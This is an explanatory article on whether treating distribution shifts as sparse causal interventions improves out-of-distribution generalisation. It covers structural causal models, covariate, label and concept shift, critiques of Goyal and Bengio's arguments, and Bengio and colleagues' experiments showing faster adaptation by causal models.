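# Treating distribution shifts as sparse causal interventions: does the assumption improve out-of-distribution generalisation?

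## Causal models, interventions and distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution of a machine learning system's training data and that of the data it receives in use. A model that used to predict well can predict badly after a hospital buys a new scanner, a disease becomes more common in winter, or a shop opens in another country. Researchers call performance under such a shift out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) argued that learning systems would generalise better in this sense if their designers built in certain assumptions. One of these is the sparse-change assumption, that most changes in distribution start at one or a few causal variables. The proposal draws on statistical learning theory, which concerns what a sample reveals about the distribution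 it came from, and on causal modelling, which concerns how a system responds to interventions.

### Why a guarantee does not carry over

Most learning theory assumes that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Given enough examples, and a set of candidate rules that is not too rich, a rule's average error on the training sample is then close to its average error on new examples, because the sample is representative of them. This reasoning fails if the distributions differ. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme example in which photographs of cats and dogs stay the same but the meanings of the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. A classifier's accuracy would fall from 99% to 1%, and no number of unlabelled photographs would reveal the change.

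In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed that some natural assumptions about distribution shift are too weak to guarantee success on the new distribution. In a simple example, points lie along a line at a tiny, even spacing. The training distribution covers the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the test distribution covers the even-numbered points, all with label 1. No point ever has two different labels, so the labelling rule never changes, and the two sets interleave so finely that their inputs are almost the same. Yet a rule that predicts 0 everywhere is perfect in training and wrong on every test point. Unlabelled test points don't help, since they would look the same if their labels were 0. Ben-David and colleagues proved that, without labelled examples from the new distribution, no algorithm can guarantee success from a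 constant labelling rule and similar inputs alone. Some single rule in the candidate set must also do well on both distributions.

These theorems describe the worst case, and real shifts are rarely so unfavourable. They show that any guarantee must rest on an assumption about how the two distributions are related. Recent theory also relies on such a relationship. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) aims to bound error on the new distribution in terms of error on the old one and a measure of the shift.

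An assumption of this kind is an inductive bias, meaning a preference built into a learning algorithm for some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Every learning algorithm has one, and the "no free lunch" theorem, which Goyal and Bengio take as their starting point, implies that an algorithm can do better than others on some distributions only by doing worse on the rest. Image networks, for example, commonly apply the same pattern detector at every position in the picture, which helps because a cat looks much the same wherever it appears. Bias and data can substitute for each other, so Goyal and Bengio expect a good bias to help mainly when there are few examples of the new distribution.

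### A causal model with three variables

A structural causal model consists of a set of variables, a graph of arrows from direct causes to effects, and one assignment for each variable. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write the assignments as

$$X_i := f_i(\mathrm{PA}_i, U_i),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_i$ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of $X_i$, and $U_i$ is a random noise term for everything the model leaves unexplained. The noise terms are independent of one another, and the graph has no loops. The sign := matters. It means that the right-hand side produces the left, so one cannot rearrange it as one would an equation.

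Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, have an example with social status $S$, income $I$ and health $H$. Status affects both income and health, and income affects health:

$$S \to I, \qquad S \to H, \qquad I \to H.$$

The graph yields a way of writing the joint distribution as a product, the causal factorisation:

$$P(S, I, H) = P(S)\,P(I \mid S)\,P(H \mid S, I).$$

Each factor in the causal factorisation is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes, and each describes a causal mechanism. Other factorisations, such as $P(H)\,P(I \mid H)\,P(S \mid I, H)$, are also mathematically correct. But $P(S \mid I, H)$ doesn't describe a mechanism, because no real process determines people's social status from their health and income. If a change in the labour market alters $P(I \mid S)$, only one factor changes in the causal factorisation, while all three generally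 change in the other.

A hidden confounder is an unobserved variable that influences both the inputs and the target. For example, status would be a hidden confounder if a researcher recorded only income and health. Such a variable can make two others correlate when neither affects the other, or distort the apparent size of a real effect.

### Interventions

An intervention changes one or more mechanisms and leaves the others as they were. Suppose a government assigned incomes by lottery. Income would no longer depend on status, and this is a hard intervention. Suppose instead that it paid everyone an extra \$10,000 a year. Income would still depend on status, but in a different way, and this is a soft intervention. With a tilde over the factor that has changed, the three situations are:

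$$\text{no intervention:} \quad P(S)\,P(I \mid S)\,P(H \mid S, I)$$
$$\text{hard:} \quad P(S)\,\tilde{P}(I)\,P(H \mid S, I)$$
$$\text{soft:} \quad P(S)\,\tilde{P}(I \mid S)\,P(H \mid S, I)$$

Both interventions replace only the middle factor. People's health may well change, since income affects it, but the mechanism that produces health from status and income stays the same. A hard intervention can also fix income at a single value, in which case $\tilde{P}(I)$ puts all its probability on that value.

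The hard version deletes the arrow from status to income, and so removes any correlation between income and health that is due to status alone. This is why medical trials assign treatments at random. The soft version keeps the arrow, so the confounding remains. Eberhardt and Scheines treat the two as ends of a continuum. Similarly, *PACER* (2026), on inferring causal graphs from experimental data, describes a hard intervention as the limit of a soft one in which the variable's new conditional distribution no longer depends on its parents. *Generative Intervention Models for Causal Perturbation Modeling* (2024) gives complete gene knockout as an example of a hard intervention and gene silencing as an example of a soft one.

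Causal language can describe distribution shift only because an intervention need not be deliberate. Schölkopf and colleagues count a passively observed change of setting as an intervention whose target the learner does not know. For example, a new scanner changes the mechanism that produces images from patients, whether or not anyone thinks of it as an experiment.

### Why observations alone seldom reveal the direction of cause

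Across Europe, the frequency of storks predicts the human birth rate reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third factor such as economic development might affect both. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that all three causal graphs can produce the same distributions over storks and births, so no sample, however large, can distinguish them without further assumptions.

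Two causal models can have the same joint distribution but imply different effects of an intervention. In the first model, $X$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and $Y$ equals $X$ plus independent zero-mean Gaussian noise of variance 1. In the second, $Y$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and $X$ equals half of $Y$ plus independent zero-mean Gaussian noise of variance ½. The joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ is identical in both, but if an intervention sets $X$ to 5, the mean of $Y$ is 5 in the first model and 0 in the second.

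The problem is general. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states that the observational distribution never determines all the interventional ones, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a related theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues that covers almost all structural causal models. With extra assumptions, one can still recover a good deal of causal information. If the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, then in most cases only one direction fits the data, as Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues explain in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012). The exception is a straight line with Gaussian noise, as in the calculation above. A third variable can also help, because graphs over three variables imply testable patterns of conditional independence, although $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3$ and the same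 chain with its arrows reversed imply the same pattern. Data from more than one setting can help too, since a change that leaves one candidate mechanism alone may alter its rival.

### Environments and pooled training

An environment, or domain, is a setting from which data come, such as a particular hospital, state or year, and each has its own distribution. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), combines the data from all environments and picks the rule with the lowest average error on the pooled data.

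Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, use a three-variable chain to show what can go wrong. The task is to predict $Y$ from its cause $X_1$ and its effect $X_2$:

$$X_1 := N_1, \qquad Y := X_1 + N_Y, \qquad X_2 := Y + N_2.$$

All the noise is Gaussian with mean 0. $N_2$ has variance 1, and $N_1$ and $N_Y$ share a variance $\sigma^2$ that is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The best linear rule within a single environment puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the cause, $X_1$, and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on the effect, $X_2$. The effect gets a weight of about 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. ERM on an equal mixture of the two gives it a weight of 0.94, because the mean squared error of this rule is about 0.94, compared with 15 for a rule that uses the cause alone.

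If the mechanism behind $X_2$ then changes so that the variance of $N_2$ rises from 1 to 100, the squared error of the ERM rule rises to about 88, while the error of the rule that predicts $Y$ from $X_1$ alone stays at 15. Arjovsky and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a new environment sets $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, and the ERM prediction is off by more than 900,000. They allow arbitrary changes to $X_1$ and $X_2$ but only bounded noise in $Y$, so the rule with weight 1 on the cause and 0 on the effect is the only one whose worst-case error is finite. However, that rule was far less accurate than the ERM rule before the mechanism changed.

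A zero-shot test measures a learner's error in a new environment without giving it any examples from the new distribution. A few-shot test first lets the learner adjust to a handful of examples. *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) measures both kinds of performance on the same networks. A learner can do badly on the first test and well on the second. In the chain above, the ERM rule fails the zero-shot test badly, but it has only two weights to re-estimate and might recover after a few dozen examples. A rule that uses only the cause has little to relearn.

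### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine learning has an older classification of shifts that need not mention causes. It starts from the two ways of factorising the joint distribution of an input $X$ and a target $Y$:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y).$$

Under covariate shift, the input distribution $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons of them. Under label shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same, as when an outbreak makes pneumonia more common without changing how it affects a patient's lungs. Under concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ itself changes. For example, people in different parts of the United States use different names for the same soft drink, so a system that has learned the name used in one region will be wrong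 in another.

The categories overlap more than their names suggest. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a clinic whose classifier flags pneumonia in 0.1 per cent of patients in summer and 5 per cent in January. Say that the classifier catches half of all true cases and wrongly flags one healthy patient in a thousand. If only the prevalence $q$ has changed, it must satisfy

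$$0.5\,q + 0.001\,(1 - q) = 0.05,$$

which gives a prevalence of nearly 10 per cent. Lipton and colleagues generalise this sum to any number of classes and prove that the estimate converges on the truth as data accumulate, without a single new label, provided that the classifier's errors are not degenerate and that training included every class. That is a lot to get from one assumption about what stayed the same. But consider what the outbreak does to $P(Y \mid X)$. If nine in ten pneumonia patients cough, and one in ten of everybody else, then the probability of pneumonia given a cough goes from under 1 per cent to about 50. Someone who tracked only that quantity would report a concept shift, although the disease causes coughs exactly as it did before.

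In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues noted that covariate shift is the natural assumption when the input causes the target, and label shift when the target causes the input. In both cases, the distribution of the cause changes but the mechanism from cause to effect stays the same.

### Independent causal mechanisms

That observation rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which knowing or changing one mechanism gives no information about the others. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate it with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, where altitude $A$ affects average temperature $T$. The two countries have different mixes of high and low stations, so $P(A)$ and the joint distribution differ. $P(T \mid A)$ should be nearly the same, because the same physics makes high places cold in both countries. The reverse conditional $P(A \mid T)$ need not be, because it also depends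 on the mix of altitudes.

The principle makes two claims. The first, about influence, is that intervening on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. The second, about information, is that a full description of one mechanism does not help in describing another. Schölkopf and colleagues make the second claim precise in terms of data compression. If the mechanisms are independent and each is written as a string of bits, compressing the strings together saves no more space than compressing them separately. Both claims are assumptions about the world. In 2012 Schölkopf and colleagues called the principle plausible for a mechanism of nature that does not change with the input it receives. This describes mountain air well, but it is less obviously true of a market whose participants react to each other.

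This independence is between mechanisms, not variables. Altitude and temperature are strongly correlated in both countries because of the mechanism $P(T \mid A)$.

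## The assumption that changes start at a few causal variables

Even if causal mechanisms are independent, many of them can change at once. In a system with a hundred mechanisms, thirty might change in the same year for unrelated reasons. The sparse-change assumption is that this is unusual. Goyal and Bengio include it in a table of inductive biases they would like to add to deep learning. They hold that distributions change because of causal interventions, and that the source of the change is "sparse and localized in the appropriate semantic space". A semantic space describes the data using the kind of variables people name, such as objects and their properties, rather than pixels or sensor readings. They argue that a learner using such a description can account for most changes by modifying one or a few variables or mechanisms.

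The word "most" allows exceptions. The assumption is about where a change starts, so the change can still spread to many variables. It also holds only in the "appropriate" space, which a model usually has to learn.

### How the assumption developed

In 2012, Schölkopf and colleagues used an early form of the assumption in a problem they called localising a distribution change. A researcher has old data on a cause $C$ and its effect $E$, but new data on $E$ alone, and the distribution of $E$ has changed. Either a change in the distribution of $C$ or a change in the mechanism that produces $E$ from $C$ might be responsible. Schölkopf and colleagues sketched some ways to decide between the two when the effect equals a function of the cause plus noise, assuming that only one had changed. If both can change, many combinations fit the new data. They also mentioned cases, due to Storkey, in which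 both change, for instance because the two data sets correspond to different values of a common cause of $C$ and $E$.

In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) extended the idea to any number of mechanisms and assumed that only one or a few change at a time. They acknowledged that this assumption is hard to verify directly and instead tested one of its consequences, that a model with the right causal structure should adapt faster.

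Schölkopf and colleagues gave the assumption its other name, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*. Their version is more cautious than Goyal and Bengio's. It covers "small" changes in distribution, which should "usually not affect all factors simultaneously" in the causal factorisation, a much weaker claim than that they affect only a few. They trace the idea to economics, where Haavelmo assumed that one structural equation can be changed without changing the others, and Simon held that the true causal order is the one that stays the same under the right sort of intervention. These older claims concern what can stay fixed when something else changes, and don't imply that most things usually do.

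Schölkopf and colleagues present the hypothesis as a consequence of independent mechanisms. This seems slightly too strong, because independence doesn't make changes rare. If ten mechanisms change independently and each has a 5 per cent chance of changing between two environments, at most one changes in 91 per cent of cases. If each has a 40 per cent chance, at most one changes in fewer than 5 per cent of cases, and four change on average. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (2026) assumes that shifts in different mechanisms are independent, and separately assumes that each mechanism has a probability below one half of differing between two contexts.

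### A formal version

Let $X_1, \dots, X_d$ be the variables, with a causal graph that is the same in every environment. For two environments $e$ and $e'$, collect the mechanisms that differ:

$$\Delta(e, e') = \{\, j : P^{e}(X_j \mid \mathrm{PA}_j) \neq P^{e'}(X_j \mid \mathrm{PA}_j) \,\}.$$

The sparse-change assumption is that $\Delta(e, e')$ is small compared with $d$ for most pairs of environments that a learner meets.

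How few mechanisms must change depends on the purpose. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf, 2022) assumes that each environment arises from a shared causal model through an intervention on an unknown set of mechanisms. It requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not, so a change to 99 mechanisms out of 100 would qualify. That can be enough to reveal something about the direction of a causal arrow, but it would be of little help to a model meant to adapt by relearning only a small part of what it had learned. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), which deals with social surveys, uses a probabilistic version of the assumption, in which each mechanism has its own unknown probability of changing in a new domain. The prior favours low probabilities,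 but data can override it if changes are common.

The definition compares environments two at a time. If ten environments each alter a different mechanism of a ten-variable system, any two of them differ in only two mechanisms, but no mechanism is constant across all ten. Perry and colleagues therefore compare pairs of environments instead of pooling them.

Missing variables can make a sparse change look dense. In the earlier model, social status affects income and health, and income affects health. If the mix of statuses in a population changes, only $P(S)$ changes. But a researcher who recorded only income and health would see changes in both $P(I)$ and $P(H \mid I)$, because people with a given income would now have a different mix of statuses. The mechanisms for income and health would still be the same. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* distinguishes intrinsic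 shifts in the full system from the shifts observed when some variables are missing or the sample is selective.

### Rain and umbrellas

Bengio and colleagues use rain and open umbrellas to illustrate why the causal direction matters. Let $A = 1$ if it rains and $B = 1$ if a passer-by has an open umbrella. Say that people open umbrellas with probability 0.9 when it rains and 0.1 when it doesn't, and that a wet season raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.6. Three numbers describe the joint distribution in either factorisation:

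| Factorisation | Quantity | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$ | $P(A=1)$ | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| | $P(B=1 \mid A=1)$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| | $P(B=1 \mid A=0)$ | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reverse, $P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$ | $P(B=1)$ | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| | $P(A=1 \mid B=1)$ | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| | $P(A=1 \mid B=0)$ | 0.03 | 0.14 |

If $A$ and $B$ are binary, one parameter changes in the causal factorisation and three change in the reverse one. If each variable takes $N$ values, Bengio and colleagues count $N-1$ changed parameters in the causal factorisation and $N^2-1$ in the reverse one, so the gap grows quadratically with $N$.

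The same thing happens if the other mechanism changes. Suppose the season stays dry but, because of strong winds, only half of people open an umbrella in the rain. In the causal factorisation, only the 0.9 changes, to 0.5. In the reverse one, 0.26 becomes 0.18, 0.69 becomes 0.56 and 0.03 becomes 0.12. Perry and colleagues prove that, for any two variables, a change in either causal mechanism changes both factors of the reverse factorisation, provided that no influences happen to cancel exactly. A researcher who knows that only one mechanism has changed can therefore tell from the changes which variable is the cause. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) likewise shows that variation in the cause alone, or in the mechanism alone, is enough to identify the causal direction.

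One can construct a change that is sparse in the reverse factorisation, but it looks contrived. For $P(B=1)$ to rise from 0.26 to 0.58 while $P(A \mid B)$ stays the same, the probability of rain would have to rise from 0.2 to 0.41, and people's habits would have to change so that the probability of $B=1$ rises from 0.9 to 0.97 in the rain and from 0.1 to 0.30 in the dry. No single event would plausibly do all of this. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) makes this point with a real experiment in which a child places a ball on a sloping track and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. One action is enough to change either the distribution of the cause or the mechanism from height to speed. Choosing an older child, who will tend to start the ball higher up, changes the first, and moving the barriers changes the second. To change the distribution of speeds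 but keep the distribution of heights given speed, someone would have to change both the starting heights and the barriers, and tune one change against the other.

Whether a change is sparse therefore depends on the variables and the factorisation. *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, by Schölkopf and colleagues, gives the example of a scene in which a robot's finger moves and a cube falls. The change starts at one finger if the scene is described by objects and their positions, but if it is described by pixels, many values change with no obvious order. Even a small change in the lighting can alter every pixel in the image.

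### Sparse sources and widespread effects

A change that starts at one variable can alter the distribution of everything downstream. In the wet season, for example, the share of people with open umbrellas more than doubles, although people decide whether to open one exactly as before. *Causal Network Discovery from Interventional Count Data with Latent Linear DAGs* (2026) shows that when genes affect one another linearly, an intervention on one can shift the average activity of many others. Suppose four genes form a chain in which a unit increase in one raises the next by 0.8. If an experimenter changes only the first gene's mechanism, raising its average activity by 1, the averages of the other three rise by 0.8, 0.64 and 0.51.

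The assumption can hold even when everything seems to change at once. To count the changes that matter, we have to compare each variable's distribution *given its direct causes*, which requires knowing those causes. A sparse change can still matter a great deal to whoever has to act on it. In Goyal and Bengio's example, someone locks a few doors in a labyrinth, and the best route may then be completely different.

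### The reasons for believing it

Goyal and Bengio's main reason for this assumption is that actions are local. An action happens at a particular time and place, so it can directly affect only a few high-level variables, and any other changes are consequences of changes in those variables. Bengio and colleagues argue similarly that agents find it hard to influence many causal variables at once.

The argument from locality is convincing for a single action, but two environments usually differ by more than one. In a hospital, many people take many actions between one year's data and the next. Suppose that a system has 20 mechanisms and that each action changes one of them, chosen at random. After one action, one mechanism has changed. On average, about 8 have changed after 10 actions, and more than 18 after 50. If the argument is right, it supports sparse change between snapshots taken close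 together, but it gives much less support for sparse change between two countries or two decades.

Locality in space also doesn't guarantee that an action affects few variables, particularly when the variables are aggregates. Janzing and Garrido Mejia ask which economic policies should count as interventions on gross national product, a quantity spread across a whole economy, and find no clear answer. They also consider the hours that a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These add up to 24, so nobody can change one of them alone, even though all four are semantic variables that people name and reason about.

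Goyal and Bengio's remaining reasons come from language. People can often explain a change in a few words, frequently in one sentence, and Goyal and Bengio call this a very strong clue that the source of the change is local. Some examples support them. "The heating broke" explains why a house is cold, why the pipes froze and why everyone is wearing a coat. But a short sentence can also describe a change to many mechanisms. If "she moved to Japan", the language around her, the food and the side of the road people drive on all change together. There may also be a selection effect, since people explain to each other only the changes they are able to explain. Goyal and Bengio would accept part of this, because they intend their assumptions to cover only the knowledge that people can put into words and leave the rest to a separate, intuitive part of the system.

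They also point out that when existing words can't easily explain a change, people coin new ones. A new word names a hidden variable, and adding that variable to the model makes the change easy to explain. "Recession" is a reasonable example. Falling sales, job losses and bankruptcies look like separate changes until someone treats them as effects of a recession. This is good evidence that people look for sparse explanations, but weaker evidence that changes in the world are sparse, because a new variable can make almost any change look sparse.

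Goyal and Bengio also name a source of change other than interventions. An environment may not have settled into a stable long-run pattern during the learner's lifetime, or the learner's own behaviour may still be changing, so that it keeps visiting new parts of the world. Their examples include moving to a different country and reaching a new level of a video game. The two sources overlap, since moving is itself an action. But Goyal and Bengio claim that locality comes automatically only for changes due to interventions, and nothing in their argument implies that a move abroad is sparse from the mover's point of view. The move changes only one variable, the person's location, and language and traffic depend on it through mechanisms that were there all along. But this helps only a learner that already knows how language and traffic depend on location.

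### Whether the assumption can be refuted

The assumption is almost unfalsifiable if we can choose the variables after seeing the change. For example, if two environments differ in every mechanism, we can add a variable that records which environment each example came from, with an arrow from it to every other variable. Then only one factor differs between the environments, the distribution of the new variable. Perry and colleagues use such a variable for bookkeeping, but they count the arrows leaving it, so they can still identify a dense change that counting only the changed factors would miss.

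Janzing and Garrido Mejia raise a related worry about circularity. An intervention on a variable is usually defined as an action that directly affects only that variable. Applying this definition requires already knowing the causal graph, so it is circular to then define causes as whatever interventions reveal. They propose to start from a list of elementary actions and to define the causal structure as the one in which each action changes a single mechanism. Goyal and Bengio similarly suggest that a good clue to a causal variable is the existence of actions that control it without directly influencing most others. On this approach, sparse change is part of the definition of causal structure, so it is no longer a discovery about that structure.

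The assumption can still fail if someone fixes the list of actions first. In one of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's examples, a player with an urn of red and blue balls may swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and may add or remove red balls. The number of blue balls then counts as the cause and the number of red balls as the effect, because swaps change the number of blue balls but keep the total constant, while adding or removing red balls leaves the number of blue balls unchanged. If the player may also add a blue ball, that action changes the number of blue balls without changing the number of red ones, so it breaks the relation that swaps preserve. Treating the number of red balls as the cause doesn't work either, since swapping a red ball for a blue one and removing a red ball both lower the number of red balls but have different effects on the number of blue balls. With these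 two variables, no causal direction makes every action change a single mechanism.

Researchers can also make the assumption testable by fixing the variables and the graph before looking at the new environment, or by choosing them using some environments and counting the changed mechanisms in others. They can then find that most mechanisms changed. In practice, this tests the assumption together with the choice of variables, so a defender can always blame the variables. That defence would start to look weak if most mechanisms changed under several reasonable choices of variables.

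The assumption can also be read as a rule for a learner instead of a factual claim. Goyal and Bengio describe attributing each change to as few mechanisms as possible, which resembles a preference for simple theories. Such a rule can't be false, but it will be useless if changes usually involve many mechanisms in every description that a learner could find.

### Other meanings of "sparse"

A causal graph is sparse if each variable has few direct causes. Goyal and Bengio propose this sparsity as a bias related to sparse change but separate from it. They motivate it with sentences such as "If I drop the ball, it will fall", which relate very few concepts but still support a strong prediction. Either property can hold without the other. Only one mechanism might change in a graph where every variable affects all the later ones, or every mechanism might change at once in a simple chain.

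A predictor is sparse if it uses few of the available features. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that sparse predictors generalise to a new distribution if the relevant features keep roughly the same distribution. The other features may change by any amount, so the result doesn't require that only a few variables change.

Aaronson and colleagues face the same problem about the choice of variables in Nelson Goodman's "grue" riddle. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is equally good evidence that emeralds are green and that they are grue. Aaronson and colleagues prefer "green" because it depends only on whether the stone is an emerald, while "grue" also depends on the date. But people who had grown up with "grue" as a basic word would need a date to define "green". The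 number of features a concept depends on therefore varies with the choice of basic features, just as the number of changed mechanisms varies with the choice of variables.

Sparse neural activity is also different from a sparse causal change, because it describes how the model responds and not what changed in the world. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, found that activity in a language model's last layer is concentrated in fewer dimensions when the input is harder or less familiar.

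### The argument in four premises

Goyal and Bengio don't set out their case as a formal argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Shifts in distribution come from interventions, including ones that nobody intended or recorded.
2. Each shift changes few mechanisms, if one describes the data in the right variables.
3. A learner can find those variables, or something close enough to them, from the data it has.
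4. A learner organised around those variables and mechanisms predicts better after a shift, or relearns faster, than one that isn't.

The fourth premise covers both zero-shot and few-shot performance. Suppose the wet season arrives and someone wants to infer rain from umbrellas. Until it has evidence about the new season, a learner with the right causal model will still put the probability of rain given an open umbrella at 0.69, when the true figure is now 0.93. It then has to re-estimate one number, while a learner with the reverse factorisation has to re-estimate three. So the first three premises make faster relearning plausible, but they don't imply good predictions without new data. Good predictions without new data also require that the prediction not depend on the mechanism that changed, as when someone predicts umbrellas from rain and only the weather has changed.

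## Relearning faster when few mechanisms change

The easiest way to test whether the right causal model relearns faster is to supply the causal variables instead of making the learner find them. Bengio and colleagues started with nearly the smallest possible case, in which one observed variable, $A$, causes another, $B$, and each has $N$ possible values. They fitted two models to the same data. The causal model, $A \to B$, stores one table of probabilities for $A$ and another for $B$ given $A$. The reverse model, $B \to A$, stores a table for $B$ and another for $A$ given $B$.

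Before the distribution shifts, the two models fit the data equally well. Either factorisation can represent any joint distribution of $A$ and $B$, so the best-fitting tables in both models reproduce the training frequencies exactly.

The distribution of $A$ then changes at random, while $P(B \mid A)$ stays the same. The models still have identical joint distributions, so they initially fit the new environment equally badly. Any later difference between them must come from how they learn, so the experiment isolates the few-shot benefit. Both models adapt to new examples by gradient steps, and each step adjusts every parameter slightly to make those examples more probable. The training procedure doesn't specify which mechanism changed.

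### Why the causal model has less to relearn

Bengio and colleagues proved that the expected gradient is zero for a table that conditions on the right direct causes, fitted the training distribution perfectly, and describes a mechanism that has not changed. Such a table already has the best possible values for the new data, so on average no small adjustment improves it. The proof starts from the fact that the gradient of $\log p$ is the gradient of $p$ divided by $p$. Averaging over data that follow $p$ multiplies each term by $p$, which leaves the gradient of the total probability. That gradient is zero because probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are.

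In the causal model, the table for $B$ given $A$ meets all three conditions, and only the table for $A$ needs to change, whereas both tables generally need to change in the reverse model. The causal model must therefore re-estimate $N-1$ numbers and the reverse model $N^2-1$, by the same parameter count as in the rain and umbrella example. These are 9 and 99 numbers when $N = 10$. The number of examples needed to fit a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so Bengio and colleagues expected the causal model to need about $1/N$ as many examples.

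They noted that the advantage would be smaller if $P(B \mid A)$ changed instead. The causal model would then have to re-estimate 90 numbers, only slightly fewer than 99. In a larger graph, even a partly correct model can help, because each additional mechanism it specifies correctly is one less to relearn when the change happens elsewhere.

To test the prediction for $N = 10$, Bengio and colleagues drew 100 training distributions at random and, for each, 100 new distributions of $A$, giving 10,000 runs. After every gradient step, they measured how well each model predicted a large test set from the new distribution. The causal model improved faster. The gap was widest within the first 10 to 20 examples and then closed, because with enough data the reverse model learns the new distribution just as well. The causal model's advantage therefore matters a lot with 15 new examples but very little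 with several thousand.

### Adaptation speed as a training signal

If the correct direction adapts faster, a learner can use the speed of adaptation to find out which direction is correct. Bengio and colleagues give the learner a structural parameter $\gamma$ and treat $\sigma(\gamma) = 1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$ as its degree of belief that $A$ causes $B$. In each episode, the distribution changes and both models adapt to a small sample from the new one. Let $\mathcal{L}_{A \to B}$ be the product of the probabilities that the causal model assigns to the new examples as it goes along, and $\mathcal{L}_{B \to A}$ the same product for the reverse model. A model that adapts quickly starts assigning high probabilities early, so its product is larger. The learner then adjusts $\gamma$ to reduce the regret

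$$\mathcal{R} = -\log\big[\sigma(\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{A \to B} + (1-\sigma(\gamma))\,\mathcal{L}_{B \to A}\big].$$

The gradient of the regret has a simple form. With $\Delta = \log \mathcal{L}_{A \to B} - \log \mathcal{L}_{B \to A}$,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial \gamma} = \sigma(\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma + \Delta).$$

The second term is the belief that Bayes' rule would give after the episode. Suppose the learner starts undecided, with $\gamma = 0$, and the causal model's log-likelihood is higher by 1. The gradient is then $0.50 - 0.73 = -0.23$, so a step of gradient descent raises $\gamma$. Bengio and colleagues proved that, over many episodes, the belief converges to certainty in whichever direction has the higher expected log-likelihood.

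Each episode in the main experiment had 20 examples and two gradient steps. The episodes have to be short because the two models become indistinguishable again after training on plenty of new data. The belief started at even odds and converged to the correct direction within 500 episodes, for both $N = 10$ and $N = 100$. The method also worked when $B$ was a random curved function of $A$ plus noise, and when both variables were Gaussian vectors with a linear relationship. With small neural networks instead of tables, 50 to 100 episodes were enough.

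For larger graphs, Bengio and colleagues propose keeping a separate belief about each possible arrow. The number of graphs grows exponentially with the number of variables, but they show that the regret splits into one term per variable, so the learner can update its beliefs about each variable's causes separately. They tested this version on only two variables. Hundreds of separate changes in distribution would also be hard to find in real data. All of these experiments changed the cause, the case where the parameter count predicts the largest advantage.

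In a further experiment, Bengio and colleagues had the learner find the variables as well. They mixed $A$ and $B$ by rotating them through an angle that the learner didn't know, so that each observed quantity was a combination of the two. The learner applied its own rotation, ran the two models on the result, and adjusted both $\gamma$ and its angle to reduce the regret. Two angles were correct, one that recovered $A$ and $B$ in order and one that recovered them swapped, and over 1,000 rounds the learner settled on one of these. This shows that the regret contains some information about what the variables are. But the encoder, which was the learner's rotation, had only one adjustable number, and the learner already had the right number of variables and the right kind of transformation. An encoder for images has millions of adjustable numbers and has to be learned without being given either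 of these.

### Why counting parameters is not enough

The parameter count turns out to be an unreliable guide. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, pointed out that the standard guarantees for stochastic gradient descent, which updates a model on one random example at a time, typically don't depend on how many parameters have to change. After $T$ steps, the expected error of the averaged parameters is at most

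$$\frac{\lVert\theta^{(0)} - \theta^*\rVert^2/c \;+\; c\,G^2}{2\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\theta^{(0)}$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ is the nearest optimum for the new distribution, $c$ sets the step size and $G$ limits the size of the gradients. $G$ is the same for both models, so the main difference between them is the squared distance that the parameters have to travel. A hundred parameters that each move slightly can have less ground to cover than one that moves a long way.

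This is an upper bound, so a model with a smaller distance won't necessarily learn faster. Le Priol and colleagues therefore checked the proxy in simulations, and found that models with a smaller distance tended to have a lower error after 100 examples.

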